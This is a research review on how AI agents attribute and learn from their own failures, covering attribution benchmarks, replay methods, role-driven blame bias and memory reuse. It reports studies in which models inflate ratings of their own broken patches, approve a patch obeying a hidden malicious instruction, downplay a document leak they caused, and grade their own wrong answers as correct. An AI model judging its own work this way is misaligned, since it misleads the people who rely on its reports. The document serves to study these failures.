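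The definition assumes that everything afterwards goes right, so it does not imply that the same agent would have succeeded if someone had corrected that one step. The agent might have made another mistake soon afterwards.

The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with one decisive step marked in each. A model's answer counts as correct only if it matches that step exactly, though some researchers also report how often answers fall within one step of it. *AgenTracer* reports that the leading reasoning models of its time were generally less than 10% accurate.

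Newer models have done better on other runs, but still miss most mistakes. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark, TRAVERSE, from 1,423 agent runs and asked six large models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in each. The best scores were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. The runs average about 30 steps, so a random guess would be right only a few per cent of the time. Accuracy fell as runs got longer.

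Training seems to help more than size. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models. When they used Scout to choose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This is good evidence that Scout's judgements are useful, although picking the best attempt does not require knowing exactly why the others failed.

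*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.1 misidentified the step that caused a failure, it frequently chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as checking or submitting the answer. A writer might draw the lesson "check your work before submitting" from such a mistake. That advice is reasonable, but it would not stop the invoice agent from opening the wrong year again.

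### From the location to the explanation

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, tested whether models could both locate a failure and explain it. Their benchmark has 1,821 recorded runs from six kinds of task, including text games, household chores, shopping and travel planning. They asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, both now well behind the leading models, three questions about each run.

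The first question was whether the run contained a failure worth addressing. Both models answered correctly about 94% of the time, but the researchers had selected runs for their failures, so a model that always answered yes would have done well. On travel planning, where the mistakes were subtler, accuracy was only 60% for Qwen and 66% for GPT-4.1.

For the second question, the model had to give the range of steps in which the failure occurred. The score is the number of steps that are in both the model's range and the correct one, divided by the total number of steps the two ranges cover. If the failure spans steps 10 to 14 and the model gives 12 to 16, the ranges share three of the seven steps they cover, for a score of 0.43. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57 and Qwen 0.46.

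For the third question, Huang and colleagues supplied the correct range and asked what had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the right category of failure 56% of the time and Qwen 45%. Each model got through all three stages, with a location score of at least 0.6 and a correct explanation, in fewer than 30% of runs.

The reference answers are uncertain. Two AI models wrote them independently, and a human expert resolved their disagreements about the most important failures. The models' agreement on the category of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 depending on the task, on a scale where 0 is chance. Some explanations counted as wrong may therefore have been defensible.

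Huang and colleagues also measured whether agents later avoided a similar mistake. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided it 48.5% of the time when the model had answered all three questions about the original run correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. The published counts imply that the rate was only about 21% when the model had located the error correctly but explained it wrongly, so a diagnosis of that kind seems to have done more harm than good.

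This pattern fits the idea that agents need the right explanation, but doesn't establish it. The figures pool six kinds of task, and some mistakes may be easier both to explain and to avoid. Differences in task difficulty could produce the association, just as they made the useless rereading step look helpful.

### Is there one right answer?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that models score badly mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. The researchers had three experienced AI engineers read 289 runs and mark every step they thought had led to failure, without guidance on what a good strategy would be. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three engineers, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One engineer might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another thinks it reasonable to start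 by writing code.

In and colleagues then asked models to mark failed steps several times and ranked the steps by how often each was marked. They scored this ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the engineers' votes. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter runs, it scored 0.79, and a random ranking scored 0.31.

These results show that exact-match scores can make models look worse than they are. But when two engineers disagree, one or both may be wrong, and nobody reran the agents to see which corrections would have worked. Ambiguity also can't explain all of the models' errors. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the annotators had a definite rule for what counted as a mistake. Their agreement on the first mistake in a run was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance, but the large models missed that mistake in more than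 two-thirds of runs.

### Imagined repairs

The simplest way to locate a mistake in a run is to have a model read the run and judge where the mistake occurred. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits that judgement into smaller ones and combines them by fixed rules. In one of the paper's examples, an agent assumes without checking at step 5 that a parameter is 40. It uses the value in a calculation at step 12 and gives the user a wrong result at step 20. The user objects that the configuration specifies 42.

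SIRCA works backwards from the complaint or, if there is none, from a message about the failure. A model labels earlier steps according to whether they introduced the error, passed it on or made it visible. A program discards labels whose supporting quotations do not appear in the run and links the remaining steps in a graph of how the error could have spread. The model then proposes up to four repairs, such as checking the configuration at step 5, and estimates how fully each would solve the problem.

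Next comes what Jiang and colleagues call a static intervention. The program deletes the repaired steps from the graph and measures how much of the connection between the suspected steps and the complaint disappears. It gives each set of repairs a score:

score = 0.50 × blocking + 0.35 × sufficiency + 0.15 × minimality − penalty

Blocking is the fraction of the connection that disappears. Sufficiency is the model's estimate of how well the repairs would work, and minimality is its estimate of how little they would change. The penalty is 0.03 for each proposal after the first. This score makes up 65% of the final score. The other 35% reflects how strong the evidence is that the chosen steps introduced the error.

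This procedure is more disciplined than asking for an opinion, since the model has to quote evidence and compare alternatives. But the labels and estimates are still a model's judgements, and nobody checks them by running the repaired agent. Deleting a step from a graph also differs from correcting it. Checking the configuration at step 5 would have changed steps 12 and 20, whereas deleting step 5 leaves their links to the complaint intact.

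The blocking measure can therefore favour the wrong step. Suppose the three steps form a chain and have equally strong connections to the complaint. Deleting step 5 removes only a third of the total connection, while deleting step 20 removes all of it, because the other two steps reach the complaint through step 20. SIRCA normally requires blocking of at least 0.8, so step 5 would not qualify on its own. The other parts of the method have to shift the result back towards the origin of the error.

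On Who&When, SIRCA identified the exact step in 44.4% of the shorter runs, compared with about 32.5% for the best earlier method that Jiang and colleagues tested. Across five underlying models, its accuracy ranged from 40% to 52% on the shorter runs and from 22% to 31% on the longer ones. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

These figures may not carry over to ordinary use, where an agent has no answer key. Who&When accepts only one step as the cause of a failure, so Jiang and colleagues added a stage that reads the task's correct answer and applies extra rules. One such rule can move the blame from a late scrolling action to an earlier search. The main results do not show how much of the gain came from this stage. On 50 telecommunications runs with real user complaints, SIRCA found more of the true causes than a model asked directly (36% compared with about 27%), but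 on average only 20% of the steps it named were true causes, compared with 23% for the model asked directly.

### Running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished run is not enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a study that found poor checking of results to be common in failed runs, but also present in many successful ones. They propose returning the agent to the point where the suspected cause occurred, changing only that cause and letting the agent continue.

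*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates how much a step contributed to a failure by changing that step and running the agent forward many times. If an agent wrongly issued a refund in 80% of continuations from the original step and 20% after the change, the step would account for 60 percentage points of the risk. The method can also divide responsibility between steps. In a simulated case where two steps combined to cause a failure, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. A writer that had to name one cause would have missed half of the explanation. So far, Shah has validated the method only on simulated cases with known causes.

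Researchers can use the same idea to build better benchmarks. *Who&When Pro* starts with successful runs, replays each one exactly up to some point and then inserts a single error. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, except where the agent would have failed by chance from that point anyway. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collects 220 natural failures and the systems that produced them, so that other researchers can rerun those systems.

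Rerunning an agent is often difficult. The invoice agent can't return a supplier's website to its state on the afternoon of the failure. Even in a simulation, a saved state can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but in 20 of the 24 cases they behaved differently from the original run. The saved state had left out the environment's position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. The pass-or-fail result was the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

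## How a model's role changes where it places blame

When nobody can rerun an agent, the explanation of its failure depends on who reads the record. The model that acted and a model told to review someone else's work can draw different conclusions from the same record. Psychologists have long looked for a similar difference between people who explain their own behaviour and people who watch them. They have named biases to describe this difference, but the evidence for those biases is mixed.

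### Three biases in people

The fundamental attribution error, or correspondence bias, is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour too much by their character and too little by their circumstances. A psychology textbook from Lumen Learning describes a quiz in which one student, Joe, used his own knowledge to write the hardest questions he could, and another, Stan, answered only one of the five correctly. Observers rated Joe as significantly more intelligent, although Stan might have looked just as clever if he had written the questions.

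Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for one's successes and blame circumstances for one's failures. Actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency for people to attribute their own behaviour to circumstances, while observers attribute the same behaviour to the person who acted.

The table shows which kind of cause each bias leads people to favour. A dash means that the bias makes no prediction.

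| Bias | Own failure | Own success | Another's failure | Another's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | – | – | Internal | Internal |
| Self-serving bias | External | Internal | – | – |
| Actor-observer asymmetry | External | External | Internal | Internal |

Self-serving bias and actor-observer asymmetry both predict that people will make excuses for their own failures, but they make different predictions about successes. A test that uses only failures therefore can't distinguish between them.

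In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined the results of 173 published studies and found almost no actor-observer asymmetry overall, though textbooks had long treated it as well established. After he corrected for the possibility that studies with null results had gone unpublished, the average effect was zero. The predicted asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. Self-serving bias would produce this pattern without any general difference between actors and observers.

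Psychologists also disagree about whether the fundamental attribution error is always an error. Walker, Smith and Vul have argued that it can be rational when observers are unsure how strongly a situation affects behaviour. A similar calculation applies to agents. Suppose half of all agents are careless, and that on a slow website careless agents fail 90% of the time and careful ones 60%. An observer who knows the site was slow and sees an agent fail should raise the probability that the agent is careless from 50% to 60% (0.45/0.75). The slow site explains much of the failure, but the failure is still some evidence that the agent is careless. Showing that an observer has blamed the agent too much therefore requires knowing how strongly both the site and the agent's carelessness affect failure.

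### One run, two roles

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models blame different causes when only their role changes. For its Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, GPT-5.1 wrote 200 short records of failures, with instructions to leave the cause open. In half of them an agent works for a human user, and in the other half one agent carries out another's plan. In one record, an agent asks another to "clean up the code" in a file, and the second agent deletes 12 lines of unused code. The request is vague, but the second agent could have asked what it meant.

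Each model judged every record twice, once as the actor, when it was told that it had done the work itself, and once as the observer, when it was told that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one (such as the request). The table gives results for four of the six models, out of 100 records of each kind.

| Model | Who gave the task | Only the observer blamed the agent | Only the actor blamed the agent | Both blamed the agent | Neither blamed the agent |
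|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Human | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Human | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Human | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Human | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | Agent | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | Agent | 23 | 10 | 33 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agent | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 |

Models can also change their answers at random, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often. GPT-5's split of 22 to 1 is far too uneven to be random, but chance would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.1's 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Li and colleagues report that the asymmetry appears in over 20% of cases for most models. The rate exceeds 20% for all six models when the other party is an agent, but for only two when it is a human.

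A changed verdict proves that the model is inconsistent, because both calls received the same record and the role added no evidence about the cause. In ordinary life, the person who acted often knows something the onlooker doesn't, which can justify different explanations.

But the change does not show which verdict was wrong, because the records were designed to have no correct answer. The actor may be making excuses, or the observer may be too harsh. For the deleted code, a sensible judge might blame both parties, which the forced choice did not allow.

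The two roles differ in their instructions as well as in who did the work. The observer is told it is a reviewer, and reviewers are supposed to find faults. That label alone might make a model blame the agent more often, even when reviewing its own work. Calling the actor a reviewer too would test this, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

GPT-5.1's consistency in the human cases doesn't prove it was fair either, because a model that always blamed the agent would also be consistent. There were only 42 cases between two agents in which it blamed the one that did the work regardless of which role it judged from. Li and colleagues suggest that models tend to side with human users. Another possible reason is that the agent deserves more of the blame in the human cases, because the instructions for writing them called for a user who leaves out something that "seems obvious to a human".

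A model that tends to side with the user could still write useless lessons. If a user asks for the March invoice but means April's, a model that always blames the agent might store advice to read invoices more carefully.

### Failures with a known cause

To find out which verdicts were wrong, Li and colleagues built two more datasets, one from financial questions (FinQA) and one from questions that require a database query (Spider). One part of the system retrieves information, and another uses it to answer the question. The researchers knew which information each question required, so they could label the cause as external to the answering part if any of that information was missing, and internal if it was all there but the answer was wrong. The remaining cases were correct.

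These labels are much more reliable than an opinion about an ambiguous record, but they cannot show that missing information was the only problem. An agent that lacked a table might still have misread it if given it.

The roles in this experiment were less neutral, however, because the prompts made the model either a defensive executor or a critical observer. A model that makes excuses after being told to be defensive may only be following instructions. The rates of changed verdicts on these datasets, which ranged from 18% to 53% for three larger models, are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would make excuses unprompted.

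The researchers used the labels to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reach the same verdict from either role. They call the result ReTAS, for "Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis". The model first writes the explanation its role suggests, then checks it against the retrieved information. Finally, it settles on a cause and decides whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it.

Training had two stages. GPT-5.1 wrote pairs of examples that began from opposite roles and ended with the same correct label, and the small model learned to imitate them. It then practised by producing eight responses to each question, and the training program adjusted it towards the ones with the highest reward:

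reward = 1 × format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer

The next table compares ReTAS with the same model before training. "Asymmetry" is the share of cases in which the actor blamed an external cause and the observer blamed an internal one.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | FinQA: correct cause | FinQA: asymmetry | Spider: correct cause | Spider: asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
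| Three-step prompt, no training | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The three steps seem to help even without training. ReTAS also named the correct cause more often than three larger models, the best of which reached 54.9% on FinQA and 55.6% on Spider, but those models had not trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same datasets, as ReTAS had. Most of the improvement came from imitation, since accuracy was already 67.7% on FinQA and 61.2% on Spider without the second stage. Li and colleagues do not report training a model on the same labels without the three steps, so it is unclear how much the steps added beyond the labels.

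ReTAS's 61.4% on Spider is also lower than a model could score by giving the same verdict every time. Of the 1,034 test cases, 672 were correct, so always answering "no error" would score 65%. If the score covers only the failures, always blaming the agent's reasoning would score 77%. Neither strategy would be useful to an agent. On FinQA, ReTAS beats any constant answer.

After training on FinQA alone, ReTAS also showed less asymmetry on the ambiguous failures between agents (11%, compared with 29% for the original Qwen3-4B). It blamed the agent less often than the other models did in the human cases. Li and colleagues present this as a fairer division of responsibility, but we can't tell whether those verdicts were more accurate because the failures have no known cause.

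### How a model rates its own work

The models that judged the records in the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark had not really produced them, except perhaps GPT-5.1. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge something they have just produced. They studied evaluation rather than causal explanation, asking ten models to rate how correct or risky an action was, usually from 0 to 10.

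The researchers varied where the action appeared and whether it came from the model or another source. In the baseline condition, the model saw the action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, it rated the action in the same response that produced it or in a later response in the same conversation. The researchers inserted actions from other sources into the conversation as though the model had written them.

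In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real software problems, and the project's own tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a new conversation, it rated the working patch higher in 99% of random pairs of one working and one broken patch, counting ties as half. This fell to 92% when it rated them later in the conversation where it wrote them, and to 89% when it wrote and rated them in the same response. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken patches.

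In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when a model rated its own output in the conversation where it had produced it. GPT-5 recognized the same mistakes in a new conversation, so the explanation cannot be that whatever made it write a bad patch also made the patch look right. The format alone doesn't seem to explain the bias either, because Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with 99% accuracy even when the conversation presented them as Claude Sonnet 4's own.

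Some effects were large enough to matter in practice. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had sent the document. Such extreme changes also occurred in the opposite direction, but five to ten times less often. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

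Simply telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. This makes the results of Li and colleagues harder to interpret, because their actor learned its role mainly from being told that it had done the work. The reviewer's job description may have mattered more than authorship. But rating a patch and choosing whom to blame are different tasks, so a statement of authorship could affect blame even if it doesn't affect ratings.

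Results were mixed for work the models had not produced. In a set of 200 computer tasks written in advance, including phishing emails, models often rated an action as less risky when the conversation presented it as theirs. But seven of the ten models judged essays about ethical problems more harshly when the essays appeared to be their own, and the average shift across all ten was about half a point in the harsher direction. Khullar and colleagues nevertheless say that shifts in a model's own favour were more common on this task, which is hard to reconcile with their averages.

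The risk for agents that write lessons depends on how the developer sets up the reflection step. A model that receives the finished run as a document in a new conversation is close to the baseline condition. An agent that has to assess its run in the same conversation is in the condition where the bias was strongest. It might judge a broken result a success, and the memory bank would then hold a lesson about why it worked. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, and Khullar and colleagues did not test long runs.

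Asking agents about their own work can still be useful. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026), the agents in a team assessed the run separately and then voted on what had failed. This method located faults better than a single outside evaluator in all nine comparisons.

### Credit for success

Testing for self-serving bias requires successes as well as failures. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) included such a test in a survey of 30 biases in 20 models, all now old. The researchers told a model that it had completed or failed a task, then asked it to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far internal factors explained its performance. The score was the success rating minus the failure rating, divided by the larger of the two. A model that answered 5 after a success and 2 after a failure would score (5 − 2)/5,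 or 0.6. GPT-4o averaged 0.59.

The survey's test for the "fundamental attribution error" would be better named a test of actor-observer asymmetry, because the model had to explain a controversial action once as the person who did it and once as an onlooker. GPT-4o's average score was only 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). At least in this survey, the outcome affected its explanations more than its role did.

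A high score for self-serving bias does not necessarily show bias. The model had no record of its actions, so it could only guess at the cause of the outcome. If it usually succeeds at such tasks, Kelley's covariation principle gives it some reason to attribute success to its ability and failure to something unusual. Psychologists have offered a similar explanation for people.

Models also explain other people's results in this way. In *Talent or Luck?*, they tended to attribute a named person's success to effort or ability and failure to task difficulty or luck, although the smallest model, Aya-Expanse-8B, favoured external causes for both. The models were not explaining their own results, so their answers could not have been self-serving.

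A better test would therefore compare the model's explanations of its own results with its explanations of the same results by another agent:

self-serving effect = (own success − own failure) − (other's success − other's failure)

Each term is the model's rating of internal causes. If the ratings are 5 and 2 for its own runs and 4.5 and 2 for another agent's, the differences are 3 and 2.5, so the effect is only 0.5. No published study seems to have made this comparison with complete runs.

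### Similar answers, different causes

Psychologists often attribute people's self-serving bias to a desire to protect their self-esteem. None of the experiments on models shows such a motive. A model playing an executor accused of a mistake may make excuses because its training text contains many examples of people in that position doing so.

Role-playing cannot easily explain the code ratings, because Khullar and colleagues did not ask the models to defend anything. A model that has just presented a patch as a solution may tend to continue the conversation in a way that is consistent with having done so. Self-protection fits the evidence less well. If models were protecting themselves, plainly telling them that they wrote the patch should also have changed their ratings, but it hardly did. Most models also judged essays more harshly when the essays seemed to be their own, which self-protection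 would not lead them to do. Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism for future work.

A gap between how a model judges itself and how it judges others can also come from the questions it is asked. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the chance that a man or a woman at a hospital was the doctor and not the nurse. The models combined the evidence with their initial estimates almost as Bayes' rule requires. They then condemned an imaginary person who reasoned the same way, more strongly than people had in an earlier study.

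Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the model estimates a probability in the first task and judges someone's competence and morals in the second. Training a model to object to sexist remarks could change the second answer without changing the first. To show that the model treats itself more leniently, researchers would have to ask it the same moral question about its own estimate.

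## What happens when lessons are reused

Researchers test whether lessons help by comparing agents that reuse them with agents that have no memory. They need this test because a lesson that blames the wrong cause can still help, and an accurate one can do harm on a task it doesn't fit. Many of these comparisons have found gains, but the gains can disappear after even a routine change, such as a different task order. A wrong lesson can also influence the later runs that might have corrected it.

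### Gains on new tasks

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps. An agent running on GPT-5-mini attempted 244 tasks and wrote a lesson from each run and its true result. It then attempted 76 new tasks with the same apps but different contacts, files and events. For each new task, a stronger model picked the 20 most relevant lessons, and the program added them to the agent's instructions.

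Reusing lessons raised the agent's success rate, averaged over two kinds of task, from 48.3% to 56.1%. The researchers' version of ExpeL reached 50.9%, and showing the agent whole past runs instead of lessons lowered the rate to 46.4%. In one run, the agent had to reschedule an event but created a new one without deleting the original. The lesson from that run was to delete the original. When the agent later had to replace a series of wine tastings, it referred to this procedure and deleted each original event.

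Allard and colleagues also compared lessons from failures with lessons from successes.

| Lessons shown | Execution tasks (carrying out instructions) | Search tasks (finding information) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 53.6% |
| From failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% |
| From successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% |
| From both | 51.4% | 60.7% |

They suggest that failures help with search by ruling out bad strategies, while successes help with execution by reinforcing sequences that worked. The evidence for the second claim is very weak, because the difference between 50.0% and 52.1% is just three of the agent's 144 attempts at execution tasks. The difference on search tasks is much larger (57 successes in 84 attempts, compared with 40), although it comes from only 28 tasks.

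The 56.1% score also came from favourable conditions. When the agent judged its own results, it was right 70% of the time, and its score on new tasks fell to 51.2%. In another version, the agent used its lessons while still collecting them, as most memory systems do. It did better on the tasks it was learning from but scored only 50.7% on new ones. Allard and colleagues suggest that an agent already using lessons makes fewer and less varied mistakes, so its later lessons cover less of what can go wrong.

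Lessons have also helped with scientific work, though they made the agents' searches less varied. In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian had agents search for stable new materials in 30 chemical systems, with eight episodes in each. Reflection added 4.6 new stable materials per episode for a smaller Qwen model and 6.5 for a larger one. But the agents also used more of their queries on families of compounds that already looked nearly stable, and explored fewer compositions. This narrower search worked well here, but where stable materials are rarer, an agent might settle on a poor family too early. Tan and colleagues did not test that.

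### Variance and task order

Ye and colleagues got less encouraging results when they retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on web-browsing tasks. They ran each system three times, again with GPT-5-mini. They gave the model that writes the lessons the benchmark's own pass-or-fail result, so an unreliable AI judge cannot explain the findings.

In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without it. On tasks involving the software site GitLab, for example, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Each estimate of variance is rough because it comes from only three runs. But variance rose with ReasoningBank in 10 of 12 groups of tasks, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The evidence for Agent Workflow Memory is weaker, since variance rose in seven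 groups, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

An increase makes sense because early luck changes what the agent stores, which changes its later runs. A company that deploys such an agent goes through this process only once, so it could do much worse than the published average.

The order of the tasks had a larger effect. In the default order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%, but this 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the agent with no memory. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the success rate by 0.7 points in the default order and by 5.7 points in one of the shuffled orders.

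The default order tends to put easy tasks first, which probably gives the writer successful runs to learn from before the hard tasks arrive. It would not have this advantage with real users. However, Ye and colleagues tried only two shuffled orders, and ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on a second benchmark, VisualWebArena.

Memory may also add less to a stronger agent. ReasoningBank originally raised a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent's score from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 tasks. The newer agent scored 55.3% on the same tasks without memory.

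### Advice the agent could not follow

The lessons themselves are part of the explanation. For example, ReasoningBank's advice included using an API, even though the agent had only a browser. An API is a sensible suggestion after trouble with a website if the lesson's writer doesn't know the agent can't use one. No run contradicted the suggestion, because no agent could try it. Such lessons accumulated, and the agent retrieved them more and more often.

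Other lessons were to ask the user for confirmation, but nobody in the test could give it. An agent that followed this advice could keep issuing "wait" actions until it ran out of time.

A poor method can also spread because it sometimes works. When the map website failed to load, some agents estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally accurate enough to pass, so the writer recommended the method. The earlier this recommendation entered the memory bank, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks. Lucky successes had almost no effect in Nakayashiki's experiment, but the reader in that experiment could check a log of hundreds of runs, unlike the agent here.

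Ye and colleagues then showed the writer the benchmark's scoring rules and the actions that the website had rejected, and told it not to recommend APIs or human confirmation. These changes recovered 31% of the loss in the shuffled orders. The agent still did worse than it would have without memory, and the researchers do not know what caused the rest of the loss. They call unvalidated memories "unverified hypotheses".

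### Lessons applied where they do not hold

Advice to use an API was wrong for every task in the benchmark. An over-generalised lesson is harder to spot, because it was true in its original case. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares the same agent with and without individual lessons. Many lessons improved performance on similar tasks but harmed it on tasks just outside the range where they applied. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones.

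In *The Memory Trap* (2026), users let an agent skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores. Such permissions then influenced how agents acted in situations the users had not meant them to cover. Every interaction was harmless, so a filter for malicious content would have had nothing to block.

Even a correct lesson can lower an agent's overall success rate. Suppose an agent's searches get stuck in one task out of ten, and the advice "broaden the query" raises success on those tasks from 20% to 50%. That adds 3 percentage points overall. If the same advice distracts the agent on the other nine tasks and lowers success there by 5 points, it subtracts 4.5 points overall, for a net loss of 1.5 points.

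In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that lessons about failures did more harm than good in ACE, a system that keeps a growing playbook of advice in the agent's context. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the full playbook raised a small Qwen model's score from 0.186 to 0.335 out of 1, and removing the failure lessons raised it further, to 0.391. On a set of recorded website tasks, removing them raised the share of steps completed from 0.562 to 0.643. In one run, the agent had three rules in its context for recovering from failed searches. It found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

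Their remedy, Sentry, shows the agent a lesson about a failure only when that type of failure appears. It keeps the lessons outside the agent's context and checks the agent's five most recent steps for signs of trouble, such as a repeated action or a claim that the page doesn't support. When it finds one, it identifies the type of failure and shows the agent up to five lessons about it. It stores a new lesson only if the agent seems to recover within the next ten steps.

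Ji and colleagues tested the effect of timing by comparing two agents that used the same fixed playbook. Both received relevant lessons when a failure appeared, but one also had the full playbook in its context all the time. That agent scored 0.296 on WebShop, while the other scored 0.364. The lessons were identical, so their content cannot explain the difference. Moving memories elsewhere in the context may not help. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that memories that conflicted with the task did the same damage whether they appeared in the system instructions, in a tool's output or on the web page.

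Ji and colleagues also took 200 points where Sentry had intervened and continued the run twice from the same state, once with help and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with help in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in the rest. This is strong evidence that the interventions work. But if help never prevented a recovery, more than half of the recoveries with help would have happened without it. In many of the stored lessons, the repair credited with the recovery may therefore have made no difference.

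A lesson that appears only after a failure also cannot prevent the first mistake. That is acceptable when the mistake is a search that returns nothing, but not when it is a payment to the wrong person. In the study by Allard and colleagues, the agent had failure lessons in its context from the start, and this gave the best overall score. Each lesson included a description of when it applied, and a stronger model had selected the lessons for each task, which may have kept most irrelevant ones out of the context. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which approach is better.

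### Agents follow the runs they retrieve

Some agents store whole past runs as examples instead of writing lessons. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on computer networks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

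Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this resemblance does not prove that the agent copies. A better test replaced the outputs in the driving agent's retrieved examples with correct ones and changed nothing else. The agent did better immediately, which shows that errors in the examples had been affecting its driving. When the agent stored every run, it fell further behind the corrected version over time, as one would expect if errors spread from one run to the next.

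The table shows how success depended on what the agents stored. All of them began with the same initial records.

| New runs the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, at least for the first two agents. Deleting records that had led to poor results helped when the system had the right answers to check against. When the system relied on a model's judgement instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, but Xiong and colleagues also saw experience-following in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

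### Wrong runs with high grades

A deployed agent usually has no answer key, so it may grade its own runs. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, asked models factual questions, then had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. A memory bank then stores these wrong answers with grades that are too high.

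An inflated grade can increase a wrong memory's influence in two ways. The system may retrieve the memory more often, and the agent may trust it more after retrieving it. Asadolahi and colleagues derive a factor for each. Suppose there are W wrong memories and R correct ones. Honest grades would be 0 for wrong memories and 1 for correct ones, but the wrong ones get a grade of b. The system retrieves a memory with grade Q in proportion to e^(Q/T), where a lower "temperature" T favours high grades more strongly. Inflation then multiplies the wrong memories' share of retrievals by

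retrieval factor = e^(b/T) × (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T))

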